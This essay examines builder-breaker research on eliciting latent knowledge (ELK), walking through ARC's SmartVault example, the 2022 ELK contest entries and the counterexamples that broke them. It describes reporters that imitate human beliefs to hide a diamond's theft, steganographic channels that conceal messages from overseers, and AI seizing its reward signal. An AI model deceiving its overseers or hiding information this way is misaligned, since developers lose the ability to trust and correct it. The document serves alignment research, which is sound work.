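# When repeated counterexamples show that an alignment problem is unsolvable

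## What builder-breaker research is and what "unsolvable" means

Builder-breaker research is a way of working on theoretical problems in AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker describes a case in which it would fail. The builder then repairs the method or proposes a new one. One person often plays both roles. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) described his theoretical work as mostly alternating between the two. Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented the process as a two-player game and applied it to the problem named in the title, which has since become the standard example.

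That problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to train an AI to report what it knows, including facts its developers can't check. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, and it describes a weakness in every method it proposes. ARC then invited outsiders to submit their own methods through *Prizes for ELK proposals*, but no proposal from anyone has yet withstood the search for counterexamples. How much evidence these failures provide that ELK is unsolvable depends on what exactly failed and by what standard.

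### The diamond in the vault

The ELK report describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. An AI operates the building because its actuators are too complicated for people to run. People can only watch through a camera.

The core of the AI is a predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Humans rate predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video gets the highest rating.

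A video leaves things out. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Alexander, 2022) gives a simple example in which a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens and takes the real one. The humans see a diamond and give a good rating, so training makes the system more likely to let this happen again. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them. A clever enough plan could get around any fixed set of sensors, and adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it seemed an unstable arrangement.

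But to predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to take the photo into account, and in that sense it "knows" about the photo. The proposal is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they are sure of. They might use episodes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that the reporter also answers harder questions honestly.

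To see what could go wrong, the report supposes that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities that is used to infer unobserved variables from observed ones. Under this assumption, two quite different reporters fit the training data.

The direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. Suppose the predictor has a variable recording what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and picks the matching value. The human simulator does not use the predictor's conclusions about the diamond. It applies the human's own inference to the footage, the actions and the predicted video, and outputs what a person watching would believe.

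In any case that humans can check, a well-placed human would believe the truth. The two reporters therefore give the same answers throughout training and have identical loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce). The data favours neither reporter unless it contains a labelling mistake. Even one mistake favours the human simulator, which reproduces it. The reporters give different answers only when something fools the humans, and those are the cases the reporter was meant for. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help, because the two reporters agree on any example that humans can label reliably from the video.

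### How a round goes

Christiano and colleagues break a round into five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, meaning a description of how the predictor and the humans reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope training will produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, pressing for details until an inconsistency shows.

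If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy. The example of the vault with its two reporters is one round, which the breaker wins.

The builder next proposes to improve the labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the other humans watching, and then label the episode herself. Suppose a human could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software, and she used the ninth. An observer who never thought of that one would answer wrongly, so training now penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer. The breaker replies with a more thorough reporter, which does the best inference it can within human concepts and so in effect checks all hundred. This reporter matches the direct translator on anything a human operator could devise, but it still fails when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that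 no human knows.

Another idea keeps the data unchanged and penalises complicated reporters. A translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours, whereas a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, so the penalty should favour the translator. The breaker answers that the human model has a fixed size, while the predictor can be any size. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the dictionary entry for "how many people are in the room" is long. At some size the dictionary becomes larger than the human model, and the penalty then favours the simulator.

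Some rounds end less decisively. When the builder penalised computation time instead, the breaker's reply worked only if none of the training questions required very hard inference. The authors conceded that a cleverly chosen dataset might get around it, and recorded it as both a counterexample and an avenue for further research. "Broken" therefore covers everything from a decisive failure to one that nobody has managed to rule out, so a count of broken proposals is hard to interpret without knowing which kinds it includes.

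For ELK, the breaker has to show that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew the correct answer. The third condition is easiest to meet when the model correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event happened. These conditions exclude borderline cases, such as replacing the diamond atom by atom with new carbon over many years, but allow clear cases of theft, such as swapping the diamond for a fake and taking the original.

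Counterexamples can be wrong. Christiano gives an example from his work on imitative generalisation, a proposal to search for models of the world that humans can understand and that also predict well. His failure story had an AI that simulates the world atom by atom. The story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He then replaced the simulator with a predictor whose concepts are merely alien to humans, and the problem returned. The builder bears the burden of proof. Christiano wrote in the comments that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible".

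### The worst-case standard

That burden comes from the worst-case standard, under which a method fails if there is any plausible case, however unlikely, in which it goes badly wrong. The case where a neural network does all its reasoning with one tidy Bayes net counts against a method that fails in it, because the case involves no contradiction or physical impossibility. This holds even though nobody at ARC thought real networks work this way.

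Christiano and colleagues set this standard for two reasons. They feared that a method working on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and little time to find another. The standard also speeds up research, because thinking up one story in which an algorithm fails is much quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and researchers can use toy cases.

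The standard also makes the breaker's statements easy to misread. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski discusses the worry that AI systems trained on rewards will seize control of the reward signal. The breaker's point is that the reward signal can't rule out such systems, since a system that wants the reward and one that wants what the reward stands for may behave identically in training. Someone reading the literature could instead conclude that researchers confidently expect AI systems to seize control of the signal. Demski adds that the same loop works with a less strict standard, in which the builder argues only that failure is improbable and states the assumptions that make it so.

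A commenter on that post argued that the exercise is skewed because repeatedly conditioning on speculative dangers drives researchers into a small, contorted corner of the possible solutions, and they give up on simple methods whose success is an open empirical question. Demski answered that the builder is free to make that kind of empirical argument, and that any bias probably lies in how people play. I think the commenter has a point about how to read the results, whether or not the game itself is skewed. A complexity penalty might well select the direct translator for every predictor anyone ever trains. The breaker has shown only that this isn't guaranteed, and a long run of such counterexamples shows only that the proposals lack guarantees.

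### When every algorithm looks doomed

In his 2021 account, Christiano describes working with several algorithms and several failure stories at once. If he has no failure story for some class of algorithms, he looks for one that would rule out the whole class. If he can't find one, he fills in more details, because a more concrete algorithm is easier to break. If he still can't break an algorithm once it is fully specified, it is ready for someone to build and test.

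More likely, he says, everything he has will look doomed. He then studies the failure stories and tries to design an algorithm that handles them. When he can't think of one, he works out the consequences of the stories in more detail. Some may prove inconsistent or conflict with something known about the world. He may then adopt an explicit assumption that excludes them and continue working under it.

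When he has collected failure stories and has no new algorithms to try, he tries to unify and generalise the stories into an account of why alignment could be impossible. He calls this a second kind of "victory condition". Repeated failures are useful for this only once someone has turned them into an argument. Such an account would show where the fundamental difficulty lies, for instance by identifying an empirical assumption that any working method would have to make.

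The ELK report describes a similar pair of hoped-for outcomes. Either a solution works on paper, or a test case defeats every algorithm the authors can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. The second outcome is a weaker result than it may sound, because it depends on the authors' ability to think of algorithms as much as on the problem itself.

### Unsolved, unsolvable, and the formulation

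"Unsolvable" applies to a formulation, which is an exact statement of what a method must achieve, with what resources and under which assumptions. The appendix to the ELK report comes close to giving one. It starts from an ordinary AI system with an architecture, a training procedure and a loss. A solution must supply a modified architecture and a modified training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The resulting model must run about as fast as the original and do the original task about as well. When it is asked a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows is worse than some other answer.

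Each clause of the formulation affects what counts as a counterexample. For example, one of the builder's strategies uses AI assistants to speed up human science until people understand the world as well as the predictor does and can label its hardest cases. The breaker replies that this much science might take far more computation than training the predictor did. This objection is a counterexample only because the formulation limits computation, though other objections might remain without that limit.

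Hilbert's tenth problem is a clear example from mathematics. It asks for an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists. Asking about solutions in rational numbers (fractions) is a different formulation, and the earlier proof doesn't carry over to it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that nobody could define the integers within the rational numbers by the kind of formula the proof needed. The rational version stayed open until October 2026, when an OpenAI model settled it without using such a definition.

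For those fifty-odd years, the whole-number formulation was unsolvable, while the rational one was unsolved. A formulation is unsolved when nobody has found a method that works or proved that there is none. It is unsolvable if no such method exists, whether or not anyone knows that. The whole-number version was therefore as unsolvable in 1900 as in 1970, though nobody could have known it in 1900.

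The gap between a record of failures and unsolvability is a matter of which claims are about "some" and which about "every":

- A proposal is broken if there is *some* case in which it fails.
- A formulation is solvable if there is *some* proposal that fails in no case.
- A formulation is unsolvable if for *every* proposal there is some case in which it fails.

A counterexample shows that one proposal fails. Even two hundred such failures are consistent with another proposal that never fails. If there are infinitely many possible proposals, no finite list of individual failures entails that a formulation is unsolvable. The list may still be evidence that it is, but how strong that evidence is remains a separate question.

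A breaker makes more progress with counterexamples that rule out whole classes of methods. The counterexample to penalising complexity is meant to cover essentially every way of measuring complexity, and Demski holds that a good counterexample should rule out as many similar proposals as possible. In principle, counterexamples to a handful of classes could show that a problem is unsolvable, but someone would also have to prove that those classes together contain every possible method. That proof is missing when the classes are simply the ideas people happened to have.

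In an unsolvable formulation, every proposal fails in some case, but the case can differ from one proposal to the next. A single case that defeats every proposal would be a stronger result, but it is often unobtainable, because if the case is fully specified, a builder can write a method that handles only that case. Proofs of impossibility therefore often start with an arbitrary method and use it to construct a case where it fails. A procedure that does this for any proposal in a stated class is a general counterexample, and would be an exact version of Christiano's second victory.

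### Whether to expect an answer

Christiano accepted all this and still expected the game to end one way or the other. He wrote that for a certain class of theoretical problems, it is surprisingly often possible either to find a solution or to get a clear picture of why there isn't one. He couldn't say exactly which problems belong to the class, but he thought it included almost all of mathematics and theoretical computer science. Alignment in practice is messy, but worst-case alignment looked to him more like a theory problem. This was part of why he gave himself at best even odds of finding an algorithm he couldn't break.

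He named an obvious exception, P vs NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Decades of work haven't settled it. He thought problems that hard were rare, and that work on this one had at least produced results explaining why a proof is so difficult to find.

Five years later, P≠NP is still unproven, but related conjectures have been settled. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP≠VNP, an algebraic analogue of P≠NP that complexity theorists had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. The two companies had also recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain search problems have no algorithm much faster than brute force. Many researchers had accepted that conjecture largely because nobody could find such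 an algorithm. Aaronson's confidence that P≠NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then rose to 96% after the proof.

Broader evidence from the same autumn covers about 4,000 major open problems that OpenAI gave its model. Leech and colleagues count results on 372 of them. Of those results, 63% were full solutions, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it attempted. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. These results fit Christiano's hunch that theory problems tend to get solved. They don't show what share eventually will be, since most of the 4,000 remained open after that attempt and more effort may well settle others. They also cover only problems that somebody had already managed to state.

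ELK is not in that position, and Christiano raised this as a reservation about his own argument. He called the statement of the alignment problem "incredibly imprecise" because it leaves open what makes a failure story plausible and what an algorithm may assume about the world. He was still hopeful, because he felt researchers were groping towards some precise problem. He pointed out that early cryptographers also began by telling stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security. The ELK report acknowledges that it has no formal definition of knowledge, its central term, and that one is unlikely before the problem is solved. Until then, people have to judge whether a model "really knew" something.

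The vagueness hardly hinders the breaker. If the predictor has tracked the theft in detail and the reporter answers that the diamond is safe, we can call that a failure without a theory of knowledge. But a proof that ELK is unsolvable has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has described, so it needs to define what counts as a method, which cases are admissible and what knowing consists of. Choosing those definitions means choosing one formulation out of many. A reader could accept every line of the proof of the 2026 impossibility theorem for ELK, for example, and still ask whether it is about the problem ARC had in mind.

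## Recording failed proposals: the 197 entries to the ELK contest

Without a proof of that kind, the case for calling ELK unsolvable rests on failed proposals, and other people can assess this evidence only if someone has recorded how each proposal failed. The largest such record comes from a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in early 2022, which drew 197 proposals, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It had an objection to every family of proposals it described.

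ARC grouped about 90% of the entries by the counterexamples that break them. It encouraged people to publish their own entries but didn't publish them all itself, so there is no official account of the remaining twenty or so proposals or why they failed.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had expected more variety. Most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and it wrote that it "underestimated how much convergence there would be". The prizes suggest the same, since ARC offered $50,000 for a sufficiently promising proposal it hadn't thought of and nobody won more than $20,000. Some people also entered more than once. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people. The entrants had all started from the same report, along with guidance that better training data alone probably wouldn't be enough. So 197 overstates how many separate ideas the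 contest tested, but it is harder to say by how much.

### What a prize meant

Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win without solving ELK if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would have to come up with a new one. Most of the 32 prizes therefore went to proposals that handled the existing counterexamples and then failed for a new reason.

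ARC listed nine features of the predictor and the humans that make ELK hard. For example, translating between their concepts can be arbitrarily complicated, the predictor may work out what a human will believe before it works out what is true, and after some kinds of tampering no further action reveals that anything is wrong. A proposal had to work in a world with all nine at once, or the entrant could argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted each other.

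Winning a prize also became harder during the contest. Once ARC posted a new counterexample in the comments, later entries had to answer it too, so a proposal that won in January might not have won in February. ARC admitted that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and it sometimes struggled to say what counted as new. For example, several entrants proposed penalising a reporter for looking at too many of the predictor's internal variables. The counterexample to this had the same structure as one in the ELK report but was technically different, and ARC found it unclear whether such an entry deserved a prize. Most of these entries included other ingredients that took a more complex counterexample to defeat, so ARC didn't have to settle the question for them.

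The prize results are therefore a poor summary of how entries failed. ARC warned that not winning a prize wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

### What to write down

A more useful log has four items for each failure:

- the proposal
- the case that breaks it
- any new assumption that the case needs
- how sure the breaker is that the case is possible

A simple first entry is a proposal, given only an honourable mention, to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening. If the footage is identical whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera, only the direct translator gives different answers in the two cases, so rewarding variety should favour it.

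The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds a human would think consistent with the footage, then describes that world. Its answers vary a great deal, but they have nothing to do with where the diamond is. ARC had already listed the random reporter as a counterexample, so this requires no new assumption. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, then simulating a human and picking a world at random is too.

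The new assumption is the easiest item to leave out. A counterexample may work only if the predictor also has some further property. If somebody later shows that no predictor has it, the proposal is open again, but nobody will notice unless the property is in the log. The log also lets people look for a counterexample to the same proposal that assumes less. One commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered one for a proposal to penalize reporters that rely on the late stages of the predictor's computation. ARC's counterexample seemed to need tampering somewhere in the training data, and the commenter's didn't, so the case against the proposal is now stronger.

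The breaker's confidence matters because, under the worst-case standard, a counterexample only has to be possible. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* claims only that the failures it describes are possible, and explicitly doesn't estimate their probability. In one, an army of tiny machines takes apart everything in the vault and replaces it with fakes. If someone broke an egg to test whether it was real, the machines would simulate the crack and make a yolk on demand. The builder has to show that this can't happen, so "possible" covers anything from a trick that ARC thinks is always available to one that it isn't sure a computer could carry out.

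### A reporter that is useful to a second AI

The random reporter's answers vary but are useless, so many entrants proposed rewarding useful answers instead. They would train a second AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, and reward the reporter when the answers help. In the most common version, the task was to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers it computes internally. ARC lists sixteen people or teams under this idea, more than under the other five prize categories on its list combined.

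Limiting the second AI's computing power helps because it can use honest answers straight away. A random reporter's answers also depend on the predictor's activations, so in principle they carry information about those activations, but recovering it might take far too much computation.

One prizewinning version, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's *ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human ontology*, builds this into the model as a bottleneck. One part of the model turns observations into a function from questions to answers, and the other part has to make its predictions from that function. If the answers describe a diamond that is no longer there, the predictions should be less accurate.

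The breaker replied with steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. A reporter can vary the wording of an answer without changing its meaning, and the second AI can learn to read the variations. The reporter can also answer questions that humans can't settle according to a private code. ARC thought that channels like these are "essentially always available", so it didn't count their existence as a substantive new assumption. Proposals broken by steganography got only an honourable mention.

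Entrants closed these channels in two main ways. They restricted the answers, for instance by removing differences in wording or asking only questions with a few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter couldn't make each one up separately. Krakovna and colleagues suggested penalising the entropy of the answers, roughly their unpredictability, assuming that answers with hidden messages vary more than true ones.

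The breaker then needed a reporter whose answers are all consistent but still contain a message. The reporter can encode the message in its choice of which possible world to describe. Suppose that a human who had seen the footage would consider 1,024 worlds possible. The reporter describes one of them faithfully and in full, so it passes every consistency check, but its choice can carry ten bits because 2^10 = 1,024. If the footage leaves more details open, the reporter can send more bits.

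A message is easiest to hide in details unconnected to anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can deal with those by avoiding irrelevant questions. But wherever tampering is plausible, the footage also leaves many relevant details open, including whether any tampering took place. The reporter may then base its answer to that question, the one developers care about most, on the information the second AI needs.

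For this counterexample, the breaker has to assume that the reporter can efficiently encode its message in the choice of a world. ARC conceded that this may not be tractable in general, but it could imagine cases where it is, and used those. It called this a substantive additional pessimistic assumption, so it gave prizes to the proposals that only this counterexample could break.

At least some of the builders accepted the result. Krakovna and colleagues agreed that simple measures like the entropy penalty don't address the harder case. The entrant who wrote *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* called hidden information the proposal's biggest flaw, then published a longer version with further responses to the counterexamples. A log needs room for such replies because "broken" may only describe a proposal's status when the contest closed.

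### A sequence of reporters

Another group of entrants went back to penalising complexity. The original penalty failed because a large enough predictor makes the direct translator more complicated than the human simulator. These entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each, and penalising only the change from one reporter to the next.

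For a very simple predictor, direct translation may be the simplest way to answer questions, so the first reporter could well be honest. After that, switching to human simulation always adds at least some fixed amount of complexity, *s*, because the reporter has to acquire a model of human reasoning. Let *t*<sub>*k*</sub> be the complexity added by updating the translator at step *k*. With a single large step, the reporter switches to human simulation once the whole translator adds more complexity than *s*. With many small steps, it stays honest as long as each *t*<sub>*k*</sub> is smaller than *s*, however large their sum becomes. ARC compared this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates.

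The breaker attacked the assumption that a small change in the predictor means a small *t*<sub>*k*</sub>. ARC's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A predictor can work cell by cell, or it can track gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no natural halfway point between these two "modes" of prediction.

Suppose a predictor that works in cells starts to use gliders as well and averages the two predictions, giving the gliders a tiny weight at first so that its output hardly changes. To report honestly on the glider mode, the reporter immediately needs a complete translation of it, so *t*<sub>*k*</sub> jumps at that step. If it jumps above *s*, the smaller change is to keep the old translator for the cells and add a human simulator for the gliders. The resulting reporter might switch between honesty and imitation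 depending on how the predictor happens to store a fact.

ARC also considered a builder's possible reply that a predictor using both modes might need its own internal translator between gliders and cells, for instance to examine one important region in more detail, and that the reporter could build on that translator. ARC answered that it "seems easy to further assume" that the predictor would do better to use the same capacity to improve the new mode instead. That may be right, but it is another claim about how predictors develop, and ARC gave no separate evidence for it.

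### Compressing the predictor's state

A third approach was to keep the footage from the human simulator, which relies on it. If the reporter can't reconstruct the footage, it can't easily work out what a human would believe. Entrants proposed a compressor that turns the predictor's internal state into a shorter summary, which is all the reporter sees. The summary has to be good enough to answer a large set of questions, but training penalises the compressor if another AI can use the summary to reconstruct the observations.

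In the breaker's counterexample, the compressor simulates a human who sees the footage and works out what probability they would assign to each possible world. It groups together worlds that give the same answers to the chosen questions, then encodes the resulting distribution as briefly as possible. The summary reveals nothing about the footage beyond what follows from those answers, so it passes the test, even though it repeats every mistake the human would make. In theory it even does better than an honest summary, because it can discard everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a human.

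ARC was much less sure of this counterexample. The most naive version has to list every possible world, and ARC said it wasn't clear that the counterexample was computationally feasible. In some settings the ideal encoding can be approximated with little compute, but relying on that is another pessimistic assumption. ARC also thought the proposal did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to do something like honest translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others.

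Entered in a log, the three lines look like this:

| Proposal | Case that breaks it | New assumption | ARC's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI | The reporter hides messages in its wording or in arbitrary answers | None of substance | High: such channels are nearly always available |
| The same, with restricted answers and consistency checks | The reporter hides messages in its choice of a possible world | The reporter can encode information this way efficiently | ARC can imagine cases, but doubts that it is always tractable |
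| Train a sequence of reporters | The predictor adds a new mode of prediction at low weight | Learning to translate between the modes pays less than improving the new one | ARC finds this easy to assume |
| Compress the predictor's state | The compressor simulates the human | Something cheap comes close to the ideal encoding | ARC is unsure that it is computationally feasible |

The counterexamples' assumptions matter most when a builder combines proposals, for example by training a sequence of reporters and giving each one only a compressed summary. The breaker needs a single case that defeats the combination, and the two counterexamples in the table provide one only if their assumptions can hold in the same world.

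### When the counterexample is wrong

A breaker can make mistakes too, as Christiano did with his story of how imitative generalisation could fail. In the story, as *My research methodology* explains it, an AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads the data it has to predict directly from the simulation, perhaps by locating the relevant bits in a simulated computer.

The human now needs all the low-level facts to make predictions, but facts about which atoms make up a diamond don't improve those predictions. Every extra claim makes a model less probable at the outset, so adding these facts only lowers the model's score. The search therefore leaves them out, and the human ends up predicting very well without knowing where the diamond is.

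When Christiano replaced the impossible simulation with merely alien concepts, he kept the damaging part of the story, in which the facts that humans care about are an unrewarded extra. He thought the revised story could probably happen, but that more detail might expose other contradictions. A log should keep both versions because the second assumes only an unfamiliar set of concepts, which is much harder to rule out than the perfect physical simulation the first assumed.

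*Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, contains a smaller error. It considers a proposal to call a state suspicious if a short series of actions could reveal that something was wrong. In its numerical counterexample, tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo, so a simple attempt of 200 steps takes 10 to undo and an attempt of 1,100 steps takes 100. The post concludes that undoing the longer attempt takes longer than tampering from scratch, so the worst states would look the safest. The figures don't support this, because by the same formula tampering from scratch takes at least 100 steps, and it took 200 in the simple case. A minute's arithmetic shows that the objection still holds for a longer attempt, since tampering for 2,500 steps takes 240 to undo, which is more than 200.

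A more serious doubt is whether one of the nine features that entrants had to cope with is possible. In this case, the predictor is very large but has a shorter description than the human's model of the world. It might, for example, consist of simple physical laws that govern a huge number of atoms. But a good predictor also needs information about how things start out, including that the room contains people and how people think, and that information can't be described briefly. Christiano and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They doubted that it would rescue any proposal, but wrote that "the question isn't completely settled".

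As a general safeguard, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that a breaker should always be able to make a counterexample more precise on request. Its most precise counterexample uses the Game of Life. Humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally, while the predictor models individual cells. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The rules humans use for how objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

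Because the example is fully spelled out, anyone can check the comparison and see how unrealistic the predictor is. It makes inferences by going through every possible history of the grid and discarding those that don't fit the observations, which no real computer could do for a grid of that size. The example shows that translation can be more complex than simulation, but not that this would happen with a predictor anyone could build.

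### How good a failure story has to be

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is compelling enough to go back to looking for new algorithms. Shah's example was iterated amplification, a method in which people with AI assistants break hard tasks into easier pieces. As Shah remembered it, people had pointed out around 2016 that translating between two languages was a hard case when each person involved knows only one of them. Years later, Christiano published a more general objection and started work on a different algorithm. Shah thought it looked like much the same objection, stated more clearly, and wanted to know what had changed.

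Christiano answered this question in the comments to *My research methodology* with his "plausible until proven implausible" rule, which he said gave him "a pretty low bar". He said he had probably always been able to tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail. Until mid-2017 he thought something like it could work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental new ingredients. In 2021 he still didn't think anyone had written very clean arguments that the approach couldn't work.

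A story needs very little to count against a proposal. Giving up on the proposal is a separate decision, which took Christiano years and depended on his overall sense of whether the proposal could be repaired. Shah was asking mainly about that decision, but the answer about plausibility settles only whether a story counts against a proposal. Someone who reads a list of broken proposals sees that a story counted against each one, and may take this to mean that each was judged beyond repair.

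The low bar for counting a proposal as failed makes sense for research. A false alarm wastes some time on improving an algorithm that was already fine, while a missed failure could be catastrophic. But the low bar also makes the list of failures longer, because a proposal is added as soon as someone thinks of a story in which it fails, and it stays there unless someone finds a contradiction in the story. Contradictions are hard to find when the story is about the whole world and nobody can specify every detail.

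Some entries failed by default, because the entrants hadn't proved that their proposals work, although nobody has proved that they fail. Many entrants suggested using AI assistants to help people label the training data. ARC replied that a reporter could simulate the humans together with their assistants. It granted that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex to be a threat, or might even answer every question correctly, but said that showing this would take a new argument.

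Another commenter asked Christiano what "plausible" meant, since a loose enough definition would include anything physically possible. He replied that plausibility was a spectrum and there was no need to draw a firm line. He wanted the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible until it was obviously absurd. A count of failures can't show this progress, because it rises however far-fetched the latest counterexample is. That is a reason to record the breaker's confidence each time.

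The prize rule makes the problem worse. An entry won by surviving the known counterexamples, so the best proposals tend to be the ones with the most speculative refutations. If we counted a proposal in the table above as broken only when the counterexample needed no new assumption, three of the four failures would drop out. The remaining failure would be the hidden messages in the reporter's wording, which entrants had already found ways to block.

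## Checking whether the counterexamples share one cause

Suppose a log lists fifty broken proposals. If each failed because of a separate mistake, such as a badly chosen dataset or a penalty with a loophole, the next proposal might avoid all of those mistakes. But if one procedure for constructing counterexamples breaks all fifty, it will also break the next proposal of the same kind. The number of failures hardly matters, because two would be as informative as fifty if someone could show that the procedure works on every proposal of that kind.

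Demski suggests a rough way to tell these situations apart in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. If the breaker can raise only fiddly technical objections, the plan is plausible on its own terms and deserves to be worked out in more detail. A breaker who thinks the whole plan is doomed should look for a counterexample that shows this. By that standard, small, unrelated objections are compatible with steady progress, while an objection that keeps coming back is more worrying.

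### From a list of failures to a procedure

The mathematician Terence Tao has described how work on a major problem tends to go. Mathematicians solve a simple case with some method A, then extend A to a few more. Eventually they realise that A relies on a property P, which all the cases so far happen to have, and they conjecture that every case has it. Then someone finds cases without P. Mathematicians take the simplest of these cases and try to adapt A to work without P. They stop trying to modify A once it has failed in several cases and they can definitively trace the failures to the lack of P.

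At that point they give up on method A but keep working on the problem. They might borrow method B from another field and find that A handles the cases with one property and B handles the cases with another. If they can then show that every case has at least one of the two properties, they have most of a solution. Tracing the failures to P helped partly because it showed where A still works.

The same approach works for a builder-breaker log:

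1. List the premises of each counterexample, including any that the breaker took for granted.
2. Find the premises they have in common. To check one, suppose it is false and see which counterexamples still work.
3. Write a procedure that takes any proposal of a stated class and produces a case in which it fails.
4. Try the procedure on a proposal that nobody had in mind when writing it.

It is easy to find an uninformative premise that all the counterexamples share. In every ELK counterexample, some bad reporter does at least as well in training as the direct translator, but that is just what it means for a proposal to be broken. A useful premise is about the predictor or the humans, so people can investigate whether it is true without first choosing a proposal.

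### What the ELK counterexamples assume

For ELK, the obvious candidate for a shared cause is that simulating a human is simpler and faster than translating honestly. The objection to penalising complexity rested on this. Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious upper bound on how complicated translation could become as the predictor grows, though they granted that their example, a predictor that reasons in ever finer physics, couldn't be scaled up indefinitely because the physical world has finite complexity. If the predictor has 10<sup>13</sup> variables, honest translation may also be slow, because it has to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question.

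Their counterexamples to collecting better data rely on a different premise, that the predictor has information which even the best labeller available to the developers lacks. Each time the builder finds better-informed labellers, the breaker replies with a reporter that simulates them.

The premise does appear in four of the report's five counterexamples to penalising bad reporters. Two of the four answer the penalties on complexity and computation time. A third answers a proposal to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator works with only one predictor. For example, it may detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, a test that is meaningless in another predictor. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with almost any predictor. The breaker responds with a simulator that checks whether it is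 attached to a particular predictor and gives nonsense answers if it isn't. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, so the simulator can still be simpler than the translator.

The fourth proposal compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. If two episodes are almost identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. To avoid suspicion, a bad reporter has to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of episodes, which might be more work than answering honestly. The breaker replies that looking consistent to humans depends mostly on how humans reason, so the work needn't increase as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight".

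The fifth counterexample has a different basis. The proposal penalises reporters that rely on the late stages of the predictor's computation. In the breaker's story, a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that humans won't believe the diamond was stolen before it has computed whether it will be. A reporter penalised for using later stages answers "safe" at that point. The counterexample requires the predictor to compute what people will believe before it computes what is true, regardless of how much computation translation takes.

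The counterexamples to the contest entries have more varied causes. In its prize results, the Alignment Research Center described counterexamples to seventeen strategies, counting one variant separately. In six of these counterexamples, training favors the bad reporter because simulating a human, or a better-informed human, is simpler or faster than translating. Most of the rest have other causes.

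Another proposal penalises reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world has barely changed. For example, a thief might commit a series of robberies, each time putting a screen in front of the camera, which takes one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth robbery, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator describes the ninth and tenth robberies in much the same way, while the human simulator suddenly reports at the tenth that all is well.

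The breaker replies that the predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" would barely alter the list but would greatly change the world it describes, so honest answers would change abruptly too. ARC also considered making the predictor use a smoother representation, but even then a smooth change in a ball's momentum can cause an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later.

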